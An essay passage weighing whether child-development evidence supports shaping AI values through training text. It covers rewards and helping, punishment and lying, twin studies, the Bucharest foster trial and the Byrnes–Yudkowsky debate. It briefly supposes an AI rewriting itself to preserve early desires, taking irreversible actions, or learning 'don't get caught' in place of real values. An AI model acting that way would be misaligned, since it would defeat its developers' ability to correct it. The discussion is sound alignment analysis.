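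A longitudinal design shows the order of events but not their causes, because a child who is eager at 22 months may simply still be eager at 33 months. Cause is also unclear in the mothers' behaviour. Mothers who relied more on power had less willing children. Harshness may have made the children less willing, but the children also seem to have influenced their mothers. Committed compliance at 22 months correlated at −0.45 with the mother's use of power at 45 months, whereas her use of power at 22 months correlated at only −0.07 with the child's committed compliance at 45 months. This is the most lopsided pair in the data (between 33 and 45 months the two directions are about equal), and these simple correlations do not adjust for earlier behaviour. Still, some mothers probably became forceful because their children did not listen.

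*From compliance to self-regulation*, which used a larger sample of 1,364 American children, reports similar results. It finds that children progress from situational to committed compliance, and that mothers' sensitivity and children's self-regulation influence each other. This progression is compatible with Kochanska's finding that situational compliance does not lead children to adopt rules as their own, because her finding concerns differences between children. Most children may obey half-heartedly before they obey willingly, even though being more half-hearted than one's peers is a poor sign.

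Parents also share genes with their children. Kochanska and colleagues found that fearful children were better at willingly leaving the toys alone, though no better at tidying, and that children with more self-control also did well mainly with the toys. A calm, self-controlled mother might use little force and also pass on the temperament that makes force unnecessary. The researchers adjusted statistically for mothers' use of power, but this doesn't rule out that possibility. Separating the effects of parenting from those of genes requires studies of twins or adopted children.

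Studies that rely on parents' reports have a further weakness. *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* (Heikamp, Trommsdorff and colleagues, 2013) found that German children with better inhibitory control had internalised rules more fully, and that a secure attachment to the mother was part of the pattern. The 82 children took a computerised test of inhibition, but their mothers rated both attachment and internalisation, and a mother who sees her child favourably may rate both highly.

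### What rewards do to helping

Experiments avoid most of these problems because the researcher decides which child gets which treatment. Warneken and Tomasello tested 36 German toddlers in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008). An adult at a desk dropped a pen or a paper ball and tried but failed to reach it. Most toddlers picked it up and handed it over, usually before the adult had looked at them or asked.

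The researchers assigned the toddlers at random to three groups of twelve. In the first group, each time a child helped, the adult said "For this, you get a cube" and gave the child a cube to drop into a machine that jingled. In the second, she thanked and praised the child. In the third, she took the object without comment. Once a child had helped five times, the rewards and praise stopped. The adult then dropped things nine more times while the child had an attractive musical toy to play with across the room.

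Toddlers who had received no response helped on 89 per cent of these occasions, those who had received praise on 81 per cent, and those who had received cubes on 53 per cent. The difference between the first two groups is small enough to be chance. The usual explanation is that a reward gives the child a new reason to help and weakens the old one, so the child helps less when the rewards stop.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the cubes caused the drop, but only in one session with one adult, and among children who were already keen to help. Another 18 toddlers never reached the second phase, mostly because they would not leave their parent or never helped at all, and Warneken and Tomasello accept that rewards might encourage children like them. The effect was also partial, since ten of the twelve rewarded toddlers still helped at least sometimes.

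Attempts to extend the finding have had mixed results. *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) reports the same undermining effect when children give up something of their own. In *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), a student thesis that repeated the helping task with four-year-olds, none of the rewarded children stopped helping. This is only weak evidence against the original finding, since few of the original toddlers stopped helping altogether either.

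Warneken and Tomasello conclude that upbringing builds on an inclination to help and does not create it. If so, the toddlers in the experiment had nothing to internalise, because they already helped without a reward. A clumsy teaching method then made some of that helping depend on one. In the sample text for model raising, the grandfather's advice about kindness similarly promises something in return for being kind.

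### Punishment and lying

Researchers cannot ethically assign children to be beaten, so they study harsh punishment by comparing children who are already disciplined in different ways. *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (University of Toronto, 2011) describes a study in which Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee compared three- and four-year-olds at two private schools in one West African neighbourhood. At one school, teachers publicly beat children with a stick, slapped their heads or pinched them for offences as small as forgetting a pencil. Teachers at the other school used time-outs and scolding, and sent children to the principal for serious offences.

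An experimenter told each child not to peek at a toy, then left the room. Most children at both schools peeked. When the experimenter asked whether they had, nearly all the peekers at the punitive school lied, compared with just over half at the other school. The liars from the punitive school also lied more convincingly, about as well as six- and seven-year-olds in earlier studies. When asked what the toy was, they gave a wrong answer or pretended not to know, while less practised liars blurted out the name.

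Talwar and Lee call this a natural experiment, but the children were not assigned to schools at random. Their parents chose the schools, and parents who accept public beatings may also hit their children at home. McGill University reports that in a companion study of 63 slightly older children at two such schools, the parents were largely civil servants, professionals and merchants, which makes a large difference in social class less likely. However, the comparison included only one school of each kind, so any other difference between them could have produced the result. It is reasonable to conclude that frequent beatings did not make these children honest. Fear of beatings probably also taught some of them to lie, though this is less certain.

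Longer studies suggest the same conclusion but also show that the causes are hard to separate. The National University of Singapore (NUS, 2026) describes one that followed 302 families with children aged seven to nine. Harsh punishment at seven predicted more lying and cheating at eight, and deception at eight predicted harsher punishment at nine. Another study, of 479 families, assessed parenting when children were four and a half and had them play a dart game eighteen months later. Sixty-one per cent cheated, and those whose fathers enforced rules strictly with little explanation were more likely to. The researchers think strictness makes children self-critical and that they cheat to avoid looking inadequate. Parenting was assessed before the children cheated, which fits this explanation, but a father's temperament could influence the child through genes as well as through discipline. The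 second study is also only indirect evidence about Hoffman's theory, because strict fathers who explained little also tended to show less warmth, and the design does not separate the two.

An experiment with milder methods gives firmer evidence about what leads children to tell the truth. *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (2015) describes a peeking test with 372 children aged four to eight. The experimenters varied whether the children expected punishment and which appeal for honesty they heard. Some were told that the experimenter would be happy if they told the truth, and others that they would be happy with themselves. About two thirds of the children peeked, and about two thirds of those who peeked lied about it. McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn't work* (2014) reports that children were more likely to tell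 the truth either to please an adult or because they thought it was right.

Only the second of those motives looks like internalisation. A child who confesses to please someone is still acting on the response they expect, and the confession sounds the same in both cases. Honesty in such a test is therefore weak evidence of whether the child would be honest with nobody there to please.

### Shielding children and preparing them

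Most research on moral upbringing concerns what parents do after a child has misbehaved. Laura Padilla-Walker, a psychologist at Brigham Young University, studies what they do beforehand. *Helping Children Put on the Whole Armor of God*, her overview for a religious press, calls this proactive parenting. She and her colleagues held focus groups and then interviewed 40 parents of children aged 11 to 16 about media, friends and other sources of values that conflicted with the parents' own. BYU's account of the study lists four strategies. In one, "cocooning," parents keep a child away from such influences for as long as possible. In another, "pre-arming," parents expect the child to meet these influences, and discuss them with the child in advance or make fun of them together.

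Cocooning and pre-arming both have counterparts in the preparation of training text. Tice and colleagues cocooned a model by removing most discussion of AI from its corpus. The model raising sample about the fraudulent researcher is closer to pre-arming, because it keeps the bad example and adds commentary.

Interviews with 40 parents can show which strategies parents say they use and how they justify them, but not which strategy works. Comparing the teenagers afterwards would not settle this either, because parents who expect their child to have difficulty tend to choose the more active strategies. If those parents are right, prepared teenagers could get into more trouble than sheltered ones even if the preparation helped. Parents can also use different strategies at different ages, such as keeping violent films from a six-year-old and watching one with the same child at fourteen. The interviews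 do not show when it is best to switch.

### Which comes first, values or competence

Some psychologists think moral evaluation begins before a child can speak. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007), infants of 6 and 10 months watched a character try and fail to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. Given a choice between the last two, the infants preferred the helper. The study started a large literature, and many accounts of an inborn moral sense rely on it.

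Replications have been disappointing. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020), a study done with detailed advice from Hamlin, found that 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. The ManyBabies consortium then ran the hill scenario in 37 laboratories, testing 1,018 infants and getting usable data from 567. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 49 per cent of those who saw the social version chose the helper.

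That is strong evidence against a sizeable preference in this procedure. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, caution that a null result could mean that the preference is absent, that the method failed to bring it out, or that something else interfered, such as the pandemic. Other procedures still give positive results. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed infants online puppet shows in which one puppet returned a dropped ball and another took it away, and the infants looked more at the one that returned it. Infants did not reliably prefer the more helpful puppet when either puppet acted out of character even once. Woo and colleagues add that pooled estimates still favour a general preference for helpful characters, even with the failures included. But looking longer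 at a puppet is very different from holding a value, so the first premise should not rely on these studies in either direction.

There is better evidence for helping as an early capacity. *The roots of human altruism* (2008) reports that children of 14 to 18 months, most of whom can say only a few words, fetch things for adults and open cabinets for them. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) reports that toddlers help whether or not anyone is watching, and sometimes before the person knows they need help. By the definition of internalising used for rules, children did not have to internalise this behaviour.

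Concern about being watched develops later. *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* describes research that treated standing taller as a sign of pride or pleasure. Two-year-olds stood equally tall after helping someone and after seeing someone else help. Five-year-olds stood taller when they had helped, and taller still when they had an audience. So between about three and five, children gain a new reason to behave differently in public, which means they do not simply move from obeying for show to acting on principle.

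Much of children's moral development happens alongside the growth of their general abilities. Willing compliance rises fastest in the second year, just as children become able to control their impulses. *The relationship between theory of mind and moral sensitivity*, a study of 130 Chinese preschoolers, reports that four- and five-year-olds who better understand what others believe are also more sensitive to moral features of a situation, even after adjustment for verbal ability. But children also use these abilities to deceive. In the peeking experiment with 372 children, older children were more likely to lie and to keep the lie going.

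Children learn to reason explicitly about intentions, agreements and principles last, and some of this reasoning develops only after they are competent by most everyday standards. The first premise therefore holds for the middle of this development, when children learn rules and self-control together. It does not cover the early readiness to help, which precedes most teaching, or the later capacity for moral argument, which depends on years of other learning.

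These studies give little support to the larger claim that values last because they are learned early. The children in Kochanska's studies all began early. The reward experiment varied how adults responded when children helped, but every child was 20 months old. Warneken and Tomasello cite earlier work in which rewards also reduced helping among children aged 6 to 12, which suggests that the effect is not confined to one age. None of these studies gave some children the same moral teaching later than others and compared how well it lasted.

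Such a trial would be possible on a small scale. Schools could use a lottery to decide whether children take the same honesty programme at age five or eight. Researchers could then test their honesty at ten by leaving them alone with a forbidden toy or an unwinnable game. By then, the early group would have had five years to practise or forget the lesson, and the late group two. Testing each group two years after its lessons would make the delay equal, but would compare seven-year-olds with ten-year-olds.

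## How much upbringing shapes adult values

The second premise is that adults' values are stable, and govern how they use their abilities, partly because they acquired values and abilities together as children. Parents pass on genes as well as lessons, so researchers study twins and adopted children to separate the two influences.

### Comparing twins

Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes. Fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, like any other siblings. Twins of both kinds usually grow up in one household, so researchers attribute any extra resemblance between identical twins to their genes. The standard model divides the differences between people into three shares. A is the genetic share, or heritability. C is shared environment, meaning whatever non-genetic influences make children of one household alike. E is everything else, including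 friends, illness, luck and errors in the test. If r₁ is the correlation between identical twins, who come from one egg, and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins, who come from two, then

r₁ = A + C

r₂ = ½A + C

Solving these gives

A = 2(r₁ − r₂), C = 2r₂ − r₁, E = 1 − r₁

Suppose identical twins' scores on a generosity questionnaire correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.3. Heritability is then 2(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4, shared environment is 2(0.3) − 0.5 = 0.1, and everything else accounts for the remaining 0.5. These figures describe differences across a group, so the 0.1 does not mean that a tenth of any one person's generosity came from home.

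The best-known assumption behind this arithmetic is that people do not treat identical twins more alike because they know the twins are identical. If they do, the formula overstates heritability. In *Heritability* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes cites a test of this assumption involving parents who were wrong about whether their twins were identical. The results suggest that the assumption is at least reasonable.

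Byrnes also points out that the genetic share includes effects that pass through other people. If a child's inborn stubbornness makes the parents stricter, and the strictness makes the child anxious, the method counts the anxiety as genetic. Mothers in Kochanska's studies seemed to react in a similar way, becoming more forceful with children who did not listen. Heritability can therefore be high even if parents' behaviour had an effect.

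The model also assumes that couples do not resemble each other genetically, which is doubtful for values. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which partners' political values correlated at 0.58. When similar people have children together, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the estimate for shared environment comes out too high because the formula counts some of that genetic resemblance as an effect of the home. The estimate comes out too low, sometimes below zero, when genes work in combination, because identical twins share every combination and fraternal twins share few.

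Adoption studies avoid most of these problems because adoptive siblings share a home without sharing genes. Their weakness is that agencies do not place babies at random. The choice of method can change the estimate substantially. The meta-analysis *Heritability of personality* reports an average heritability of 0.47 from twin studies and 0.22 from family and adoption studies.

### Fifty years of twin studies

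*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) combined nearly every twin study published between 1958 and 2012, covering 17,804 traits in 2,748 publications. The published estimates averaged 0.49 for heritability and 0.17 for shared environment. Calculating both directly from the average twin correlations gives 0.60 and 0.04.

The two sets of figures differ partly because of how researchers choose their models. When a study's correlations imply a negative value for shared environment, researchers usually switch to a model that leaves shared environment out, and the estimate goes into the average as zero. Positive estimates go in at full size, which raises the average. On either calculation, growing up in the same home explains much less of the differences between people than genes do.

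Values are a partial exception. The table applies the formulas to Polderman and colleagues' average correlations for all traits and for three categories related to character.

| Category | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability | Shared environment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.53 |
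| Conduct disorders | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

By this measure, the home has no detectable effect on personality, some effect on conduct disorders (persistent aggression, theft and rule-breaking), and a larger effect on social values than genes have. The social values row matters most for the second premise, but it is the least certain. The correlation for fraternal twins comes from only 45 results, and the formula doubles any error in it, so the true figure for shared environment could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. Similarity between spouses probably inflates the estimate too. The published estimates for the same category average 0.27, which suggests the effect is real even if its size is unclear.

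Conduct disorders are weaker evidence about adults, since doctors diagnose them mainly in children and teenagers, most of whom still live with their parents. Across all traits, estimates of both heritability and shared environment fall after adolescence. A household could therefore affect a person's behavior much more at fifteen than at thirty.

### After people leave home

The best-known evidence that household influence fades concerns politics. In *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009) combined data on twins followed through childhood and adolescence with data on adult twins. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before adulthood, while the influence of the shared family environment grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17. A sizeable genetic influence appeared among people in their early twenties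 who had left their parents' home, and it stayed at about the same level for the rest of adult life.

The usual explanation for why genetic influence becomes more visible around age twenty, which *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* sets out, is that young adults have more freedom to choose surroundings that match their inherited tendencies. A cautious, orderly student from a family of radicals may find conservative friends at university, read what they read, and express conservative views without the family there to object.

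More recent evidence is less clear. Kandler and colleagues studied 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. They measured a preference for some social groups to rank above others, and authoritarianism, using statements such as "The real keys to the 'good life' are obedience, discipline, and virtue". Before the analysis, they predicted that genes would explain a larger share of the variation in these attitudes in the older groups, but they did not find a significantly larger share for either attitude. For authoritarianism, influences that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings were unimportant at 15 and significant in the adult groups.

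Parenting probably didn't cause this last effect, because other siblings also have the same parents. A more likely explanation is that twins are the same age and may have the same friends. The analysis did find that parents passed on authoritarianism by non-genetic means as well as genetic ones, though not the preference for hierarchy.

Neither study is conclusive. Kandler and colleagues used only four questions for each attitude, and the answers were not very consistent with one another. Both studies also compared teenagers with different people from an older generation, so some of the apparent effects of age could be effects of when people were born. Kandler and colleagues cite two other studies whose results match the 2009 pattern. The fading is probably real for general political outlook, but it does not seem to apply to every social attitude.

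Parents' influence does not disappear altogether either. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* describes a study of 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the seven attitudes measured, parents had influenced their children through the environment as well as through genes. The environmental effect was largest for political orientation and egalitarianism, while the genetic effect was largest for religiousness and social liberalism. Because adopted children do not inherit their adoptive parents' genes, this is good evidence that some of a household's influence persists for a decade or more after the children leave.

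The result for religiousness may seem surprising, since most religious people belong to the religion they grew up in. Byrnes explains this by distinguishing which group a person belongs to from how they belong to it. Research he cites finds that shared environment strongly affects people's religious affiliation and which political party they identify with, but not how liberal or conservative they are overall. He calls this "setting defaults". Someone from a Catholic family will probably describe themselves as Catholic at forty, but their family has less influence on whether they go to Mass. This should worry advocates of raising AI, who would gain little from a system that identifies with honesty without being honest.

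### Children raised in institutions

Twin and adoption studies mostly cover families that function reasonably well. A trial in Romania tested what happens to children who have no family. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) brings together almost twenty years of the trial's results.

The trial began in 2001 with 136 children aged between 6 and 31 months, whose parents had abandoned them at or soon after birth. They lived in six institutions in Bucharest, where each carer looked after many children. The researchers drew names from a hat and assigned 68 children to foster families and 68 to care as usual. Foster care barely existed there, so the researchers recruited and trained 56 families themselves. They did not keep any child in an institution for the sake of the study. The authorities later moved most of the comparison group into families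 as well, and by the age of 18 all but 13 of that group had been in family care.

Even so, the groups remained different. Across assessments from 30 months to 16–18 years, the foster group scored an average of 0.39 standard deviations higher on IQ, 0.28 higher on physical growth, and 0.25 lower on psychiatric symptoms. The largest mental health benefits were in how the children formed relationships. Foster care had no clear effect on a measure of electrical activity in the brain. The effects stayed about the same size as the children grew up.

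Because the children were chosen at random for foster care, genes cannot explain these differences. The differences probably understate the harm of institutions, since the analysis counted every child in the group they were first assigned to, even if they later lived elsewhere.

Researchers also measured callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt and of concern for others, and so are closer to values than IQ and growth are. *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) assessed these traits at age 12. The review *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports that the foster-care and care-as-usual groups did not differ significantly on the full scale, but that children in the care-as-usual group were 7.2 times as likely to score above a cut-off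 for high scores. The benefit of foster care was stronger for boys.

In a sample of this size, a ratio that large probably depends on a small number of children, and the same questionnaire also produced a null result. Family care may have protected a few children from becoming severely callous without making the average child much kinder. The boys' results were linked to how carers had responded to their distress when they were toddlers, but not to carers' warmth. That fits Hoffman's view that other people's feelings are central to moral learning. However, nobody assigned carers to be more or less responsive, so this part of the evidence is only a correlation.

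### Sensitive periods

The Bucharest trial is often relevant to arguments about sensitive periods, stages of development in which experience has effects that later experience cannot fully produce or undo. For example, people pick up a regional accent in childhood and generally keep it for life, even if they move away.

The gap between the foster group and the comparison children stayed about the same size as the comparison children moved into families. This is what we would expect if there were a sensitive period, since the comparison children might have caught up if family care worked equally well at any age. But the foster group had also spent more years in families overall, and the researchers gave their foster parents training and support that later families may not have had. A proper test would give children the same quality and amount of family care at different ages. Children in the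 foster group were placed between 7 and 33 months of age, but their age at placement wasn't random, so the researchers treat comparisons of earlier and later placement as correlational.

The institutions also deprived children of attention and stimulation, which are much more basic than moral teaching. Finding a sensitive period for attachment would not show that there is one for honesty.

The years that most shape political values may come rather late. Hatemi and colleagues note that their results resemble the "impressionable years" model, in which attitudes take shape in youth and then settle. Teenagers can already read, reason and argue with their parents by then. If moral values follow a similar course, human development offers little support for teaching them at the very start of a model's training. Whether neural networks have sensitive periods of their own is a separate question.

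### How a small share can hide a large effect

Twin studies seem to show that homes matter little, while the Bucharest trial shows that taking a child out of an institution matters a lot. Both findings can be right because twin studies estimate the share of variation between people that comes from differences between their homes, and that share depends on how much homes differ in the group studied.

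Shared environment accounts for an estimated 0.04 of the variance across all traits. If a single score could summarise all the relevant features of a home, its correlation with the outcome would be √0.04, or 0.2. Moving a child to a home one standard deviation better would then raise the outcome by 0.2 standard deviations. If the relationship stayed linear, a home five standard deviations below average would lower the outcome by one standard deviation. A twin study might include no such homes, and its estimate would still be 0.04.

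Twin and adoption studies do not measure the effects of experiences that everyone has in common. In a group of families who all speak Japanese, homes explain none of the differences in native language, because there are none, yet every child learned Japanese from other people. Moral teaching may be similar. If nearly every home teaches children not to hit, a twin study will not detect the effect of that teaching, even if all the adults in the study would be more violent without it. Finding that adoptive siblings were no more alike in their values than strangers would therefore show only that the differences between their homes had no lasting effect on those values, not that the second premise is false.

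Twin studies tend to hold culture constant, among other things. A comparison within one country cannot detect the effects of what its families have in common. A third of the studies that Polderman and colleagues collected used American twins, and very few used twins from Africa, Asia or South America. People who grow up in very different cultures hold systematically different views about how to live. Byrnes quotes research from rural Turkey in which parents valued obedience most in a child (60 per cent) and independence least (18 per cent).

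Norms can also change within a generation, far too fast for genes to be the cause. Most American mothers stopped breastfeeding in the middle of the twentieth century, and attitudes to gay people have since changed quickly. Such changes show that environments can alter values on a large scale, but they count against the idea that parents fix their children's values, because in each case many people abandoned what their parents had done or believed.

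In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, Turkheimer warns against treating a trait's heritability as a biological constant that only needs to be measured more accurately. The same caution applies to shared environment, since both would change if the range of homes changed.

### Childhood in a system that keeps learning

Byrnes thinks the small effect of homes shows that children, rather than their parents, decide whom to admire and what to copy, and that they go on deciding after they leave home. By adulthood a person has had roughly 200,000 hours of experience and has certainly tried being dishonest, vain or unkind. They have kept the habits that suited them and dropped the rest. Upbringing matters more for options that people might otherwise never discover, such as an unusual hobby or life in an obscure small town, because a parent can make a child aware of them.

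He applies the same reasoning to a future AI that would learn continuously, as a brain does. Its developers could design its childhood, but it would eventually have to work in the real world, which they do not control. There it would keep learning and settle into whatever patterns of thought and behaviour suited its disposition and its current surroundings. By disposition he chiefly means its reward function, which determines what the system finds worth doing. He would like to base this function on human social instincts. As a starting point, he suggests mostly ignoring the childhood environment.

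A simple equation (not one that Byrnes uses) shows what the argument depends on. Let v₀ be the strength of a value at the end of childhood, s the strength that suits the system's disposition and surroundings, and k the fraction of the gap between them that closes each year. After t years, the strength is

v = s + (v₀ − s)(1 − k)ᵗ

If k is 0.1, about 35 per cent of the original gap remains after ten years and 4 per cent after thirty. Childhood eventually stops mattering, but this can take decades. If k is zero, the gap never closes, and childhood fully determines adult values.

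Byrnes himself qualifies the argument along these lines. People might all drift towards the culture that suited them if they had unlimited time and experience of other cultures, but nobody has unlimited time. An AI might take irreversible actions soon after its childhood ended. It might also rewrite itself to preserve its early desires, which is easier with code than with a brain. Its childhood could also be far stranger than any human one, so the modest effects of ordinary homes on children may be a poor guide to how much it would shape the AI. He concludes that an AI's childhood environment is worth considering as a way to influence it after all.

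Early values can also influence which experiences a person has later. Someone who leaves home honest may avoid the friends and jobs that would have taught them that lying is rewarded. In the equation, this would make s depend partly on v₀, and the effect of childhood would last longer than the simple version predicts.

Current language models fit the argument only loosely. Their weights normally stay fixed after release, so k is zero during ordinary use, and conversations with users do not make a model drift from its training. Fine-tuning can still change it. Within training, the closest equivalent to leaving home is the move from pretraining to post-training, when new examples and rewards start to change the same weights.

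### Why developers are not in the position of parents

Parents have little effect on how their children turn out as adults, but the reasons for this mostly do not apply to developers who rewrite a model's training corpus. The twin studies therefore do not show that model raising is futile.

Parents supply only part of what a child experiences. Friends, teachers, neighbours and strangers supply much of the rest, and the child has a growing say in which of them to listen to. During pretraining, a model learns from the text its developers give it and has no say in the selection. Reinforcement learning is a little closer to the human case, because the model's own behaviour affects what it learns from next.

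Parents also cannot choose their child's genes, which account for about half of the variation in human traits. Developers choose the network's design, training method and rewards, so they control much of what corresponds to disposition as well as upbringing. They can also copy a model at any point, train the copies differently and compare them, which makes the equivalent of a twin study much easier to run on models than on people.

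Most importantly, twin studies tell us little about upbringings that hardly anyone has had, and a corpus in which one narrator comments on everything would be similarly far outside the range of ordinary training data. Byrnes gives the example of a gifted therapist who might, as a father, teach his children to manage their emotions so well that they rarely became depressed as adults. Existing studies cannot confirm or rule this out, because such fathers are too rare to affect the results.

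The example also shows why control over the data is not enough. Most parents would gladly raise happier children if they knew how, and a developer with complete control over a corpus still has to know what to put in it. That control is also fairly coarse. Nobody reads 15 trillion tokens, so developers rely on filters and on other models that write text for them. Coarse choices can still have visible effects. Tice and colleagues made a model less prone to misaligned choices by removing most discussion of AI from its corpus. Their experiment is much more direct evidence than twin studies of what developers can do with training text.

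## Inborn social drives and why upbringing works on humans

The third premise of the argument for raising AI is that a network would respond to good teaching roughly as a child does, because networks resemble children in whatever makes early values last. If this is false, knowing what to put in a corpus wouldn't help developers. Critics object that upbringing works on children because they are born with social drives, such as sympathy and a wish for approval, and that nobody has built such drives into a neural network.

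### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, set out this objection in the 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The title comes from an old science fiction programme he had only heard about, in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. Their captain prises a lever off its bridge and takes it back to his own ship. In the story, his ship can then pass through asteroids too, but a real lever would do nothing without the machinery it controls.

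Yudkowsky thinks people credit upbringing and overlook the brain that responds to it, because upbringing visibly varies while the brain's machinery is hidden and stays the same. Parents notice when they are patient one day and harsh the next, but they seldom notice that their child has a human brain, because every other child has one too. Heritability estimates from twin studies also leave out the genes that all children share, however much depends on them.

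The main argument comes from evolutionary biology. Suppose that a bear grows a thick coat whatever the weather, and a hare grows one only when it is cold. Both animals need genes for making fur, but the hare also needs a way to detect cold and a way to trigger fur growth in response. Its conditional response therefore takes more inherited machinery than the bear's unconditional one. A lizard in a cold room would grow no fur, yet an observer who puts the hare there and watches its coat thicken may attribute the change entirely to the cold.

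On this view, becoming kind in response to kind parents is like the hare's coat. The home provides a signal, and evolved machinery turns it into a kind adult. This machinery does not always copy what it receives. Yudkowsky gives the example of creoles, which arise when children grow up among adults who speak a makeshift mixture of languages. The children end up speaking a language with a full grammar, which the adults' mixture lacked. He also cites the Soviet Union, where posters and childhood lessons failed to produce selfless workers because no known childhood triggers selflessness on that scale in humans.

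The creole example is better, although linguists disagree about how much of the grammar comes from the parents' native languages. The Soviet example is a weak test because Soviet children also had families, friends and daily experience of shortages, and no comparison group grew up in the same country without the lessons.

Yudkowsky then considers an AI, its design unspecified, that grows up with loving parents. He says that if its design makes it maximise the number of paperclips in the universe, it will still do so as an adult. He adds that programming unconditional niceness would be easier than programming niceness that depends on a good home. A developer who could build an AI that becomes kind when loved could therefore have built a kind AI directly, and one who cannot do the easier task should not count on doing the harder one.

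The general point is sound, since an environment can't affect a learner that doesn't respond to it. The claim about which task is easier has held up less well. In 2008 Yudkowsky pictured programmers writing each response line by line. Gradient descent makes every network better at predicting whatever text it trains on, which is a very broad conditional response that nobody had to write. Conditional conduct is also easier to produce. Pretraining alone yields a base model that continues kind text kindly and cruel text cruelly, while developers work hard to get a model that behaves decently in every context.

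Training also shapes a neural network, but through different mechanisms from those that upbringing relies on in a child. A frightened child whose mother comforts him may learn to trust her, while a model trained on a transcript of the same scene learns to predict both the crying and the comforting.

### Animals in human homes

If Yudkowsky is right, a good human home should have much less effect on another species than on a child. A few families have raised chimpanzees much as they would a child. *The Ape and the Child* (1933) describes how Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son Donald for nine months, treating the two as alike as they could. Gua learned to use a spoon and to follow simple spoken requests, and at first she was ahead of Donald. She never learned to speak, and Donald started to imitate her food calls. Keith and Catherine Hayes later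 raised another chimpanzee, Viki, for several years, and with intensive training she learned to say about four recognisable words.

Each of these cases involved a single animal, and the clearest results concern language rather than values. Still, they show that a large gap can remain between two learners who share a home, even when one belongs to a species closely related to the other's and learns some household skills quickly.

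Studies of wolves are more directly about social bonds. *Attachment to Humans* (2005), by Topál, Gácsi and colleagues, compared hand-raised wolf pups with dog puppies at about four months old, using a test designed for human infants in which a carer and a stranger take turns leaving the room and coming back. The dogs treated the carer as special, but the wolves largely did not. This looked like strong evidence for inherited machinery, but Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues (2022) later found that wolves also clearly preferred a person they knew. They had raised ten wolves and twelve dogs from the age of ten days and tested them at 23 weeks. Wolves seem to have some of the machinery that responds to human care, which is not very surprising since they live in families.

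An experiment on foxes in Siberia did the opposite, changing the animals' inborn drives while keeping their upbringing much the same. Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, recounts how Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959 to breed only the tamest foxes from each generation. The researchers did not train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that any change would come from their genes. After about forty years, most of the foxes were eager for human company. This is the best evidence of the set because the researchers controlled both breeding and upbringing.

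However, evidence from animals cannot settle the question for language models. Unlike a wolf, which has mammalian instincts, a language model has no instincts and is trained on a large share of what people have written about how to treat one another.

### "Don't steal" and "don't get caught"

Yudkowsky returned to the fur coat in a chatroom conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander. They discussed a child whose parents punish him for stealing. The child could learn either "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing" from the punishment. A few people, such as sociopaths, learn only to avoid getting caught. Most acquire at least some real aversion to theft, which later grows into a sense of ethics. Psychologists would call this internalisation. Alexander asked why an AI could not do the same, and whether evolution had given humans a built-in tendency to take punishment as a moral lesson.

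Yudkowsky answered that children inherit a tendency to develop the components of human morality, which the right experiences activate and combine. He had heard that children in fairly bad situations can still develop sympathy, though he had not seen formal experiments. The Bucharest trial is loosely consistent with this, since on the full scale the children who stayed in ordinary institutional care were not significantly more callous than those in foster care. A system with different innate tendencies could receive the same punishments and develop something other than human morality.

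Alexander proposed another explanation that does not assume inborn morality. When a five-year-old tries to steal a biscuit, his brain tests two rules, "never steal" and "never steal if they'll catch you". He is so clumsy that his parents catch him even when he thinks he is safe, so the first rule works better. He settles on that simpler rule and does not test it again when he is older and more skilful.

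Simple arithmetic shows how this could work. Let g be the value of the stolen thing, c the cost of punishment, and p the chance that someone catches the thief when he believes himself unobserved. Stealing has an expected payoff of

(1 − p)g − pc

which is positive only if p is below g/(g + c). If g is 1 and c is 4, the threshold is 0.2. A child whose parents catch him nine times out of ten can expect −3.5 from each theft, so he does best never to steal. An adult with a one-in-ten chance of getting caught can expect +0.5. The rule that suited the child no longer pays, and it survives only if the adult does not go back and check.

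Yudkowsky accepted that something like this could happen with a rule that evolution had no reason to prepare people for. A child who learns never to press a red button may never find out that pressing it is fine as long as one also presses a blue button. He thought theft was different because cheating and catching cheats mattered so much to human ancestors. As evidence he cited the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Most people do badly when the rule concerns letters and numbers, but much better when the same logical problem involves catching somebody who breaks a social rule, such as a minimum drinking age. He said the usual explanation is that humans have built-in cheater detectors.

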